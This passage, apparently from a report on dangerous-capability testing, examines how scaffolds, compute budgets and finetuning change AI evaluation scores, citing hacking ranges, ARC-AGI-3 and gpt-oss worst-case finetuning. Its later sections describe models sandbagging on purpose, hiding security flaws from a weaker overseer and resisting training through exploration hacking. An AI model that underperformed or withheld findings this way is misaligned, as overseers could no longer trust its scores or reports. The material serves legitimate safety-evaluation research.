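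Small samples exaggerate some of these results. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), switching scaffolds shifted GPT-4o's score by 27 points, or four tasks out of 15. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), Liu and Han therefore added a control that most earlier studies lacked. They ran seven models in three widely used scaffolds, then repeated each combination unchanged. On 45 hard software-repair tasks, the median share of outcomes that changed was 13%, both when they switched scaffolds and when they repeated a run unchanged.

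Liu and Han also tested a larger set of 447 tasks, where they ruled out differences of more than 5 points in eight of the twelve comparisons between scaffolds. Averaged over four models, Claude Code and a minimal scaffold with a single tool differed by 0.2 points. But one model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 8 to 9 points lower in the scaffold OpenCode, apparently because OpenCode didn't continue responses that had reached the length limit. On the hard tasks, another model scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in the minimal scaffold.

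Other coding studies also find that competent scaffolds differ mainly in the number of tokens they use. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models on 642 tasks, and one model used twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports differences of up to 8 percentage points in the share of tasks solved, but up to fortyfold differences in token use.

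METR reached a similar result on its own tasks. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with 50% success. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares those two commercial products with METR's general-purpose scaffolds. When METR resampled its data, Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 a longer time horizon than METR's scaffold did in 50.7% of samples, and Codex gave GPT-5 a longer one in only 14.5%. Neither difference was significant. The commercial scaffolds were at a disadvantage because they are built for a person who checks in on the work. For example, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended its runs by offering further help, although no user was there to reply.

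The choice of scaffold may matter less in coding than in most other fields. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimated how consistently different scaffolds rank the same models, with results from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. The low estimate is very uncertain, and its interval reaches 0.58. Still, a tester who has shown that the scaffold hardly matters for repairing software shouldn't assume the same for browsing.

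### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules an AI agent has to work out by playing. The score measures how efficiently the agent uses its moves compared with people. In September 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the best score as 62.7% on ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% on what it calls the Provider Adapter harness.

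The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model has to decide what to write in its visible notes. The Provider Adapter uses the context management that OpenAI built for Astra, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work.

The two headline scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons. Comparing like with like makes the difference clearer:

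| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter and also cost less to run. At maximum effort, the run cost about $17,000 with the adapter and $26,000 without it. On the games that Astra solved both with and without the adapter, ARC Prize found that it used 49% fewer tokens with it.

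OpenAI had found the likely cause in July, when the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did surprisingly badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official set-up discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the set-up also dropped the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old material instead of deleting it raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra support the same conclusion.

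TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against a popular comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores come from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Astra still scored 62.7%, so changing the model added about 55 points and changing the harness added about 37 more.

Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%. This even larger claim deserves more caution, partly because Strands makes the scaffold it used. The two scores also probably come from different games, since Strands reports work on 25 games, the same number as in the public demonstration set. In addition, the scaffold let the model write and run programs, which the people in ARC Prize's tests couldn't do. That difference matters for comparing AI with people, but much less for judging danger,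 since an attacker can give a model whatever tools are available.

ARC Prize has a good reason to keep the Standard harness, because it allows a fair comparison between companies. But a dangerous-capability tester needs to know how much a model can do for someone who uses it well. OpenAI recommends the two settings to its ordinary customers, so a safety test without them would have missed an ability that anyone could get by following OpenAI's instructions.

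### Do the gains shrink once a developer has finetuned well?

METR's 2024 experiment suggests that gains from elicitation shrink as models improve, and some later evidence agrees. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of scaffold design, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% on a software-engineering benchmark, depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. The gap between the lowest and highest scores fell from 20 points to about 4, but the second figure covers fewer scaffolds and mixes two models, and the higher scores leave less room for improvement.

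Finetuning results fit the same pattern. Li and colleagues cite Polar, a system that finetunes a model by trial and error inside existing scaffolds. One model gained 0.6 points in Qwen Code, the scaffold made for it, and 22.6 points in Codex. Presumably its developer had already made most of the possible gains in Qwen Code.

This reading may be wrong, because people keep inventing better scaffolds and stronger models may be able to do more with them. On the harder tasks in Starace's data, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most, although Starace had predicted before collecting the data that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that a better model makes fewer errors, but that the response to an error still depends on the scaffold. They cite an automated method for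 improving scaffolds that raised GPT-5.4's score on command-line tasks from 69.7% to 77.0%.

However, a gain of 7 points isn't much more than chance can produce. According to Liu and Han, ten repeated runs of an unchanged set-up on a popular coding benchmark can differ by up to 6 points. They also cite Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), who ran one fixed model through 35 consecutive releases of the same scaffold and found no significant gain in score, although token use nearly doubled. This is close to the experiment the six-month rule calls for, but popular scaffolds have more than two releases a day, so 35 releases may cover only a few weeks.

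The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measure from different starting points. The small differences mostly come from comparing competent set-ups, while many of the large ones come from comparing a good set-up with one that handicaps the model by discarding its reasoning, cutting off its answers or letting it hang. So if a developer finetunes a model well and tests it in the conditions it was finetuned for, better prompts and scaffolds will probably raise its score only modestly, at least in coding.

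Good finetuning can make a model harder for others to test, though. Thangarajah and colleagues (2026), also cited by Liu and Han, found that models finetuned in one scaffold lost as much as 29 points in another, while models without that finetuning varied far less. DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) claims that the model's abilities carry over well between scaffolds, so the loss may be avoidable. But an outside tester with one generic scaffold can't assume this, and may underestimate a heavily finetuned model by more than one without that finetuning.

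New finetuning is therefore the change most likely to make an old test result misleading. The evidence for modest gains from scaffolds comes mainly from coding, where developers have strong commercial reasons to finetune thoroughly. They have less reason to finetune for planning a laboratory procedure or running a long deception, so larger gains may still be possible on those tasks. None of these studies measured those gains.

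## How much does the result depend on the computation spent during the test?

A tester can get a higher score without changing the model, prompt or scaffold by allowing more computation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a simulated attack on a company network that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million tokens might have concluded that no model could complete it.

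### Three ways to spend more

Letting a model reason for longer before it answers helps up to a point. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) gave two fairly small open models between 500 and 16,000 tokens to reason about each of 60 competition maths problems. Accuracy peaked at 12,000 tokens and then fell.

An agent can also take more steps, such as running another command, reading the result, and trying another approach after a mistake. Long runs eventually overflow the context window, the amount of text a model can read at once, so testers have the model replace its older steps with a summary.

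Or the tester can start again from scratch many times and count the task as solved if any attempt succeeds.

Which of these helps most depends on the task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with far larger budgets than usual. Separate attempts helped most on questions the model answers in text, and least on tasks where it works in a computer environment that keeps its earlier changes. That makes sense for a long network attack, where ten attempts that each stall at step 10 achieve less than one that reaches step 32.

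### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a model has a chance p of solving a task in one attempt. It fails with probability 1 − p, and it fails k independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. So

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model succeeds on 5% of independent attempts at a task, the chance that it fails 20 times in a row is 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, so it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. With 59 attempts, that chance passes 95%. A tester who runs the task once will therefore probably see a failure, even though an attacker who runs it all weekend will probably get at least one success.

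AISI reports a version of this number in its tests of unreleased models. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* defines pass@k as the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k runs. Testers who have made N attempts at a task, with c successes, can estimate it without assuming a value for p. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, used the standard estimate:

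pass@k = 1 − (ways to choose k of the N − c failures) / (ways to choose k of all N attempts)

With one success in ten attempts and k = 5, this gives 1 − 126/252 = 50%. Putting the measured 10% into the simpler formula gives 41%, and estimates made this way are too low on average.

The simple formula can also greatly overestimate how many problems repeated attempts will solve. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one sample each. If that had been its chance on every problem, 10,000 samples per problem would have solved about 86% of them. Brown and colleagues found that they solved 7.1%. The model presumably had a reasonable chance on a few problems and almost none on the rest, where repeated attempts helped little. So p has to be the chance of success on one particular task. If a tester uses the average over a whole test, the attempts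 aren't independent, as the formula assumes, because a failure on a task is evidence that the next attempt at it will fail too.

Attempts against a real target can also depend on each other because a failed attempt may alert the defenders.

Even when one of the attempts succeeds, the attacker has to recognise it. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of a set of maths problems in 100 samples, and to 98.4% in 10,000. But when Brown and colleagues picked the final answer by majority vote or with a trained scorer, the best improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%, so these methods missed almost all of the extra correct answers. In software, by contrast, a program can test each candidate. On a set of real bug reports with such tests, another model solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250.

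Generating more candidates can lower an agent's success rate when the agent has to choose among them itself. In one experiment in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026), a web-browsing agent that considered several plans and actions succeeded 80.6% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the same agent with an eighth of the budget.

For dangerous-capability testing, this suggests interpreting pass@k differently in different fields. An attacker can often tell fairly quickly whether a piece of software works. But a novice with 20 candidate laboratory procedures, one of them correct, may need weeks to try each and may not understand why the others failed. In that case, the formula gives an upper limit on how much the model helps the novice, and the actual help may be much lower.

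### AISI's simulated network attacks

The clearest evidence that bigger budgets matter for a dangerous skill comes from AISI's work in 2026. In March, AISI and the security company Irregular published results from their private hacking tasks, with budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow. As AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In symbols, for a budget B and a smaller starting budget B₀:

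score at B ≈ score at B₀ + g × log₂(B / B₀)

Here g is the gain per doubling of the token budget. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a 25-fold increase in tokens, or about 4.6 doublings, so g is about 5.4 percentage points. Gaining the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens.

About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. These runs cost around $10 on average and never more than $60. The expense for testers comes from repeating them across many tasks, which an attacker with one target doesn't have to do.

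AISI's individual tasks each test a narrow skill, while the simulated company network, The Last Ones, requires a model to chain together 32 steps. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Mythos Preview's results were still improving at 100 million tokens, and AISI expected further gains with more.

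In May AISI reported on a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in the model's development. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The difference from the earlier checkpoint's result is weak evidence by itself, because two sets of ten attempts by equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But the newer checkpoint also completed a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed that network before. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* concludes that capability can jump notably without a new model release. The two checkpoints share a name, and AISI reported on them about a month apart, so test reports need to include the checkpoint as well as the budget.

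OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. None of these results shows that a model could break into a well-defended company. The simulated networks had no active defenders, setting off alerts carried no penalty, and the attacker started inside the network.

AISI also converts its results into time horizons, which here measure how long a hacking task would take an expert if a model can complete it 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the time horizon of the best current models from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because the longest task in AISI's set took 12 hours when AISI described the set in May, so the increase is more certain than its size. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so AISI estimated that progress among models released over the past year was about 60%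 faster with the larger budget. A developer that keeps the token limit it chose two years ago may therefore underestimate each new model by more than the last.

### When is the budget large enough?

The natural way to check whether a test used enough computation is to increase the amount until the score stops rising. If the score is still rising when the money runs out, it is a lower bound on what the model can do. If doubling the computation again doesn't raise the score, the amount was probably sufficient for that model, scaffold and task.

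The gain depends on the proportional increase in the token budget. At 5 points per doubling, going from 1 million to 2 million tokens adds 5 points, while going from 50 million to 51 million adds about 0.14. A tester who adds a million tokens to a large budget and sees no change has therefore learned almost nothing. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a test of finding and dealing with software flaws, reports diminishing returns to time, with success rates rising substantially between 30 and 60 minutes and less between 60 and 90. But the first step doubles the time, while the second is only 0.58 of a doubling. A steady gain per doubling, like the one AISI found, would also have made the second rise smaller, so these results don't show that the gain per doubling was falling.

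On some tests, extra computation stops helping. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that graders score against doctors' criteria, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI's explanation is that more computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. METR's results suggest that agents also stop improving on some software engineering tasks at high budgets. In its theoretical note on measuring ability, METR (2026) assumes that on most current tasks extra spending helps agents less and less compared with people, but says this could change. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that bigger budgets improved some models' results at attacking systems, but that success at investigating attacks depended more on disciplined use of tools than on the size of the budget.

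A flat curve can still be misleading. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a limit on the number of turns, a timeout or poor handling of a long history can stop a score from rising while tokens remain. In their experiments they allowed up to 999 submissions per attempt and had the model summarise old material, but they describe even this as a lower bound on what simple methods can achieve. In some runs, though, including all the hacking ones, the model found out whether it had succeeded, an advantage an attacker may not always have.

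A score also stops rising when the test runs out of hard tasks. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest individual tasks in every attempt with 2.5 million tokens. More tokens could not raise its score on those six, even if the model could solve harder tasks. AISI keeps the 2.5 million token limit in its progress charts so that models can be compared over time, and because success rates without it are too high to calculate a time horizon. The limit is reasonable for tracking a trend, but it would be a poor choice for deciding that a model is safe because, as AISI acknowledges, it understates what models can do.

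Irregular suggests choosing a budget by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At a very small budget, almost nothing succeeds, so the cost per success is high. As the budget grows, this cost falls because more runs finish, then rises because extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is the most economical for an attacker who wants many successes. An attacker who needs only one, and needs it badly, may spend well beyond it, so a tester shouldn't treat that budget as a ceiling on capability.

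### Sixty-eight open problems at $300 each

Mathematics provides an unusually clear example because a computer can check a proof. In September 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI released a set of 68 unsolved conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave each of five models one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. The model had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets software verify every step. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models solved none.

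Adamczewski and Bloom also made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and some changes to the agent. Across all attempts it solved five problems:

| Problem number | Attempts that solved it | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per problem solved. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or at least $44,000 per problem solved. Part of that money was spent solving problems 74 and 126 again, so the increase in cost per problem overstates how fast the returns fell.

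Every solution to the last three problems in the table cost more than $300, so repeating the attempts with a $300 limit would not have produced any of these solutions. Problems 74 and 126 could be solved within that limit, and the extra attempts only confirmed that Astra could solve them reliably.

Astra also completed 172 attempts at 56 of the other problems and solved none. The failures on any one problem are weak evidence, because a model with a 30% chance of success per attempt would fail three times in a row about a third of the time. Together, they suggest that Astra couldn't solve most of the set at these budgets. But the extra attempts weren't a controlled experiment, because the budget, the agent set-up and the number of attempts all varied, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

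Results from other solvers also show that a failure at $300 is weak evidence about what AI in general can do. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by October 29, many of them from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. That count covers different solvers and set-ups, so it doesn't measure the effect of spending more on Astra.

### What happens when tokens get cheaper

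Astra disproved problem 1 during the benchmark run. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the test software calculated its costs at the rates of the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. At Astra's true price the disproof cost $405, so Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score. At Sol's rates the same run would have cost about $200 to $225 and would have counted, making the score 3 of 68.

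Prices matter to attackers in the same way. At q dollars per million tokens, a person with D dollars can buy D/q million tokens. If the price halves, they can buy twice as many, and under AISI's rule of thumb the success rate they can afford rises by g. Suppose the hypothetical model M gains 5 points per doubling and prices halve every six months (both numbers are invented). After six months, M's success rate on the same budget is 5 points higher, although nobody has finetuned it, written a better prompt or improved its scaffold.

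Cheaper tokens can also let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. In 2024, Brown and colleagues found that five attempts per issue with a DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of a set of software issues for $10.80 in total, while single attempts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. Here too, a set of tests identified the successful attempts.

Anthropic's six-month rule covered this only indirectly. The condition based on effective compute didn't cover this, finetuning or scaffolding. Letting a model work for longer fits fairly well with prompting and scaffolding in what Anthropic called a broad category of elicitation methods. A price cut isn't an elicitation method, and Anthropic didn't mention it. But because the company counted months, a new round of tests would have come due regardless of what had made the model more useful.

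Whether that round would have detected the change depended on its computation budget. The policy listed scaffolding, finetuning and expert prompting as examples of a realistic attacker's resources, but it didn't specify an amount of computation. A team that repeated January's tests in July with the same token limit would have met the deadline but missed the whole effect of cheaper tokens. With a fixed dollar limit, the team could have used more tokens as prices fell, just as an attacker could.

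However, testers don't need to wait six months to learn about this kind of improvement. They can't test a model in a scaffold that hasn't been invented yet, but they can pay today's price for the number of tokens that will be affordable next year. If M scores 40 with 10 million tokens and 45 with 20 million, the developer knows that halving the token price will add roughly 5 points for the same money. The policy also asked staff to forecast how a model would perform in the next round, and a measured curve of score against budget would have been a much better basis for that forecast than a single score. The curve would also have shown what an attacker with more money than expected could achieve without waiting for prices to fall.

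## Can finetuning reveal abilities that a model refuses or fails to show?

More computation doesn't help a tester whose model won't attempt the task. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored zero on a set of questions about making biological threats because it refused to answer them. After OpenAI finetuned it to be as dangerous as possible, it scored above the company's baseline for human experts (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). Finetuning can also bring out abilities that a model fails to show for reasons other than refusal, but testers then usually need correct answers to train the model on, and they may not have any.

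### Three reasons for a low score

Suppose model M solves none of ten exploit-writing tasks. It may be unable to write exploits, refusing to, or sandbagging by deliberately writing worse code than it could.

If testers suspect inability, they should try better prompts, better tools and larger budgets. If M still fails, its score of zero is real evidence that it isn't dangerous in this way. Scaffolding won't help much if M refuses the task, but refusals are usually easy to see in the output, so testers can count them and then test a helpful-only version of M. Sandbagging is harder to see, since a deliberately bad exploit looks much like an incompetent one, and removing M's refusals may not help because M isn't refusing. The best way to detect it is probably to finetune M on correct solutions and check whether its score jumps.

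Testers use helpful-only models because a refusal is a safeguard, and safeguards can fail. Roughly,

share of harmful tasks M completes for a user = share it can do × share of requests it complies with

Suppose, with invented numbers, that M can do 40% of a set of hacking tasks but complies with 5% of requests, so a user gets 2% of the tasks done. If a new jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the refusals, raised compliance to 90%, the user would get 36% done with the same model. A test of the helpful-only version would have shown the 40% from the start. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the research group FAR.AI, provides software for measuring the difference between a safety-trained model and its helpful-only version. This difference matters most when the weights are public, because safeguards are then much easier to remove, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026)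 notes.

Removing refusals can lower a model's performance, though. When Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained several models not to refuse, performance on most tasks fell. OpenAI, however, cut gpt-oss's refusal rate to nearly zero without lowering its score on a general science test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, the paper by Taylor, Black and colleagues, also warns that such training may remove only the open refusals, leaving a model that complies but quietly underperforms. A helpful-only model that scores low may therefore still be more capable than it looks.

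Below-chance scores on multiple-choice tests can reveal sandbagging, but a model can also sandbag without scoring below chance. On questions with four options, a model that knows nothing should get about 25% right by guessing, so a model that gets 5% right must know many of the answers in order to avoid them. Clinical psychologists use this reasoning to detect patients who fake memory loss. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small language models told to underperform favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. If the right answers are spread evenly, a model that always picks option A scores 25%, the same as guessing.

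### OpenAI's worst-case finetuning of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. The company assumed an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, good training infrastructure and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but who couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI took the attacker's role and used its own most effective methods on the larger of the two gpt-oss models.

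OpenAI removed the model's refusals and then trained one version for biology, with a web browser, and another for hacking, with a command line. Most of this was reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. OpenAI left out AI self-improvement, the third danger it tracks, because it judged the model to be far from a worrying level.

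OpenAI compared the results with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with its own closed model o3, which it had judged to be below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. For the biology tests, OpenAI used a helpful-only version of o3 to approximate what an attacker could get by jailbreaking o3 or splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts.

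The biology training raised many scores substantially. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the model no longer refusing and to its having a browser. The finetuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the others. On four tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. It was still much worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

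The hacking results hardly changed. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Its score on professional-level contest problems rose slightly, but within the margin of error. In simulated networks that required a chain of steps, every model scored zero without hints. OpenAI also tried finetuning on successful solutions from a stronger model and having gpt-oss choose among several possible next actions, but nothing added more than four points. Most of the failures were general, such as misjudging time limits or giving up on a promising approach. This fits the earlier evidence that a thoroughly finetuned model gains little from more finetuning of the same kind.

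OpenAI said these findings contributed to its decision to release the weights. It argued in part that on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss, so the release would add little to what attackers could already download.

The comparison with other open models probably overstates how much gpt-oss added, because OpenAI didn't give those models the same malicious finetuning, which would have raised their scores. The claim about absolute danger is weaker. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small, that their scaffolds were simple, and that further pretraining on the biology documents OpenAI had filtered out might help an attacker more than reinforcement learning did. Matching o3 also didn't leave a very comfortable margin in biology, since OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent,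 as High. Wallace and colleagues also note that a comparative argument can justify a long series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last.

The method has gained support since. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls worst-case tests under adversarial finetuning necessary before an open-weight release. It also recommends that developers consider the full range of modified versions others might make, including versions merged with other models. OpenAI's point of comparison, o3, has become outdated much faster than its method. In 2026, finding that a model is no more capable than o3 reveals little about how it compares with the frontier.

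### Models with a known hidden ability

OpenAI couldn't know how much ability its finetuning had missed. To measure that, researchers need a model whose true ability they know. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) used models that show their full ability only when the prompt contains a password. The researchers could measure that ability with the password, then try to recover it without the password and see how close they got.

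They tried this on programming, maths, explaining errors in code, and multiple-choice questions. The table gives the main results.

| What the testers had | How much finetuning recovered |
|---|---|
| One good example of a task with a long written answer | Often most of the hidden performance |
| A few hundred good multiple-choice answers | Most of it |
| Examples from a weaker model, in any number | Often far less than the full ability |
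| No good examples, but a way to mark answers right or wrong | Most of it in programming and code errors if the model's first attempts were good enough; less in maths |

One programming example can show a model which of its existing behaviours is wanted, but it can't teach the model to program. The model probably needed hundreds of multiple-choice examples because each answer is a single letter, which carries much less information than a program and is easier to memorise.

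Reinforcement learning did not fully succeed when the model's starting attempts were poor. If a model never produces a correct proof, there is no correct answer for training to reinforce. Results were worse in maths because the locked model imitated a weak model that was very bad at maths.

The result for weaker examples also applied to Anthropic's tests. Greenblatt and colleagues pointed out that Anthropic had finetuned Claude 3 on examples from an earlier Claude to elicit any dangerous abilities. If such examples recover only part of an ability, Claude 3's low scores were weaker evidence that it lacked those abilities than they seemed.

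Password-locked models from 2024 were fairly easy to unlock, so Hofstätter and colleagues built models that were harder to unlock in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). According to Taylor and colleagues' summary, finetuning still recovered the hidden ability, but steering (adjusting a model's internal activity as it runs) failed on the more robust models.

Taylor and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute and two partners, then turned the problem into a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests, and the other had to identify which ones did. The second team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internals. It classified one of the five correctly and wrongly flagged all three models that had not underperformed.

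The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It finetuned each one on a single correct solution to a test task. This exposed one of the sandbagging models, Cedar, whose scores rose even higher than they had with its password. The team had no time to try the method on tasks that needed tools, where the other sandbagging model, Oak, was hiding its ability. A later check showed that finetuning on one example would have recovered Oak's ability too.

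Other kinds of finetuning did worse. Training the models not to refuse recovered none of the missing performance. It had worked in earlier studies, probably because their training data was closer to the tests. Training on a different task worked for Cedar, which underperformed broadly, but not for Oak, which underperformed only on hacking contests. Greenblatt and colleagues had found that examples from one subject often unlocked others, but that evidently doesn't hold for every model. Testers worried about a narrow dangerous skill need examples of that skill, because training on general coding problems may not reveal it.

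The contest also showed that recovering an ability is easier than proving a model was hiding it. One model that wasn't sandbagging gained 10 points on a difficult science test after the same finetuning, so a jump in score didn't reliably identify sandbagging. This hardly matters for a capability test, because the developer needs to know how much the model can do, and the higher score is the better measure whether the first one was low by accident or by design. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers put robust elicitation ahead of detection, at least in the short term.

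### Would a real model be easier or harder to open up?

All of these models underperformed because researchers had trained them to. A future model might do it for its own reasons, for instance because it has learned that a high score leads to restrictions. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied a partial case, in which existing models underperform without any special training because of what the prompt implies about the consequences of a test.

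A real sandbagger may be easier to catch than a model trained to underperform, which does so automatically. A real one may have to reason about when to underperform, on which tasks and by how much, and testers can often read that reasoning. It may also fail to underperform when it intends to. In that same paper, models wrote in their reasoning that they would underperform on programming tasks and then produced correct code anyway.

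But a model that was really sandbagging would probably be harder to elicit. Researchers train a password-locked model to do well whenever the password appears, so the good behaviour stays easy to bring out. Greenblatt and colleagues tested part of this worry by training very small models from scratch to hide an ability. These models needed two to four times as many examples to show it as models that had learned to hide it in later finetuning, though still not many in total.

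More recent work suggests that the early models were fragile. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found, as Westover and colleagues had, that finetuning on unrelated data was often enough to remove the behavior. If almost any training removes the behavior from a model, one method's success on that model is weak evidence that the method would work on a more robust one.

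Finke and colleagues therefore built a model whose abilities are harder to elicit. It reports security flaws in code to a weaker model that stands in for a human overseer. On the harder samples, the overseer alone finds about 8% of the flaws, while the stronger model found about 71% before the researchers trained it to withhold them. The trained model reports only the flaws the overseer would probably find, although its private reasoning still identifies many of the others. It kept withholding these under repeated prompting and, to some extent, under further training. Finke and colleagues caution that new or stronger methods may succeed where theirs failed.

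A model could also resist the training itself. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen good attempts if the model makes some, so a model can keep its behaviour by reliably avoiding them, which researchers call exploration hacking. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) made models that resisted reinforcement learning in this way on tasks in biosecurity and AI research, while still performing well on related tasks. They also found that current frontier models can reason explicitly about doing this when they know enough about how they are being trained. Reasoning about the strategy is much easier than carrying it out through a long training run, so this finding is an early warning and not evidence that today's models do it.

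The success of finetuning on password-locked models is therefore fairly good evidence that it can reveal abilities missed through ordinary under-elicitation or crudely hidden by a developer. It is much weaker evidence that finetuning can do so when a capable model is actively trying to keep its score down. Taylor and colleagues make the same reservation about their own positive results.

### When nobody can write a good example

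Finetuning on examples trains a model to imitate them, so their quality limits the result. If a tester trains M on mediocre exploits, M learns to write mediocre ones, even if it could have written better. Greenblatt and colleagues found that a locked model trained on a weaker model's answers outperformed the weaker model but often remained far below its own full ability.

While experts are still better than the model, they can write a few excellent solutions to train it on, and a few may be enough. Once the model surpasses them, nobody can supply an example of its best work. Open-ended research has a similar problem even earlier, because there may be no agreed ideal answer to copy. Training a reasoning model on examples from another AI can also make it worse by disrupting its distinctive way of working through problems.

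Testers who can't write a good answer may still be able to recognise one, for example by running an exploit or checking a proof. They can then train the model with reinforcement learning, provided it makes some good attempts. This is much less practical for laboratory procedures, which are slow to check. If testers can't judge the answers at all, they have to train the model on tasks they can check and hope that the effect carries over, which it didn't do in the model Oak.

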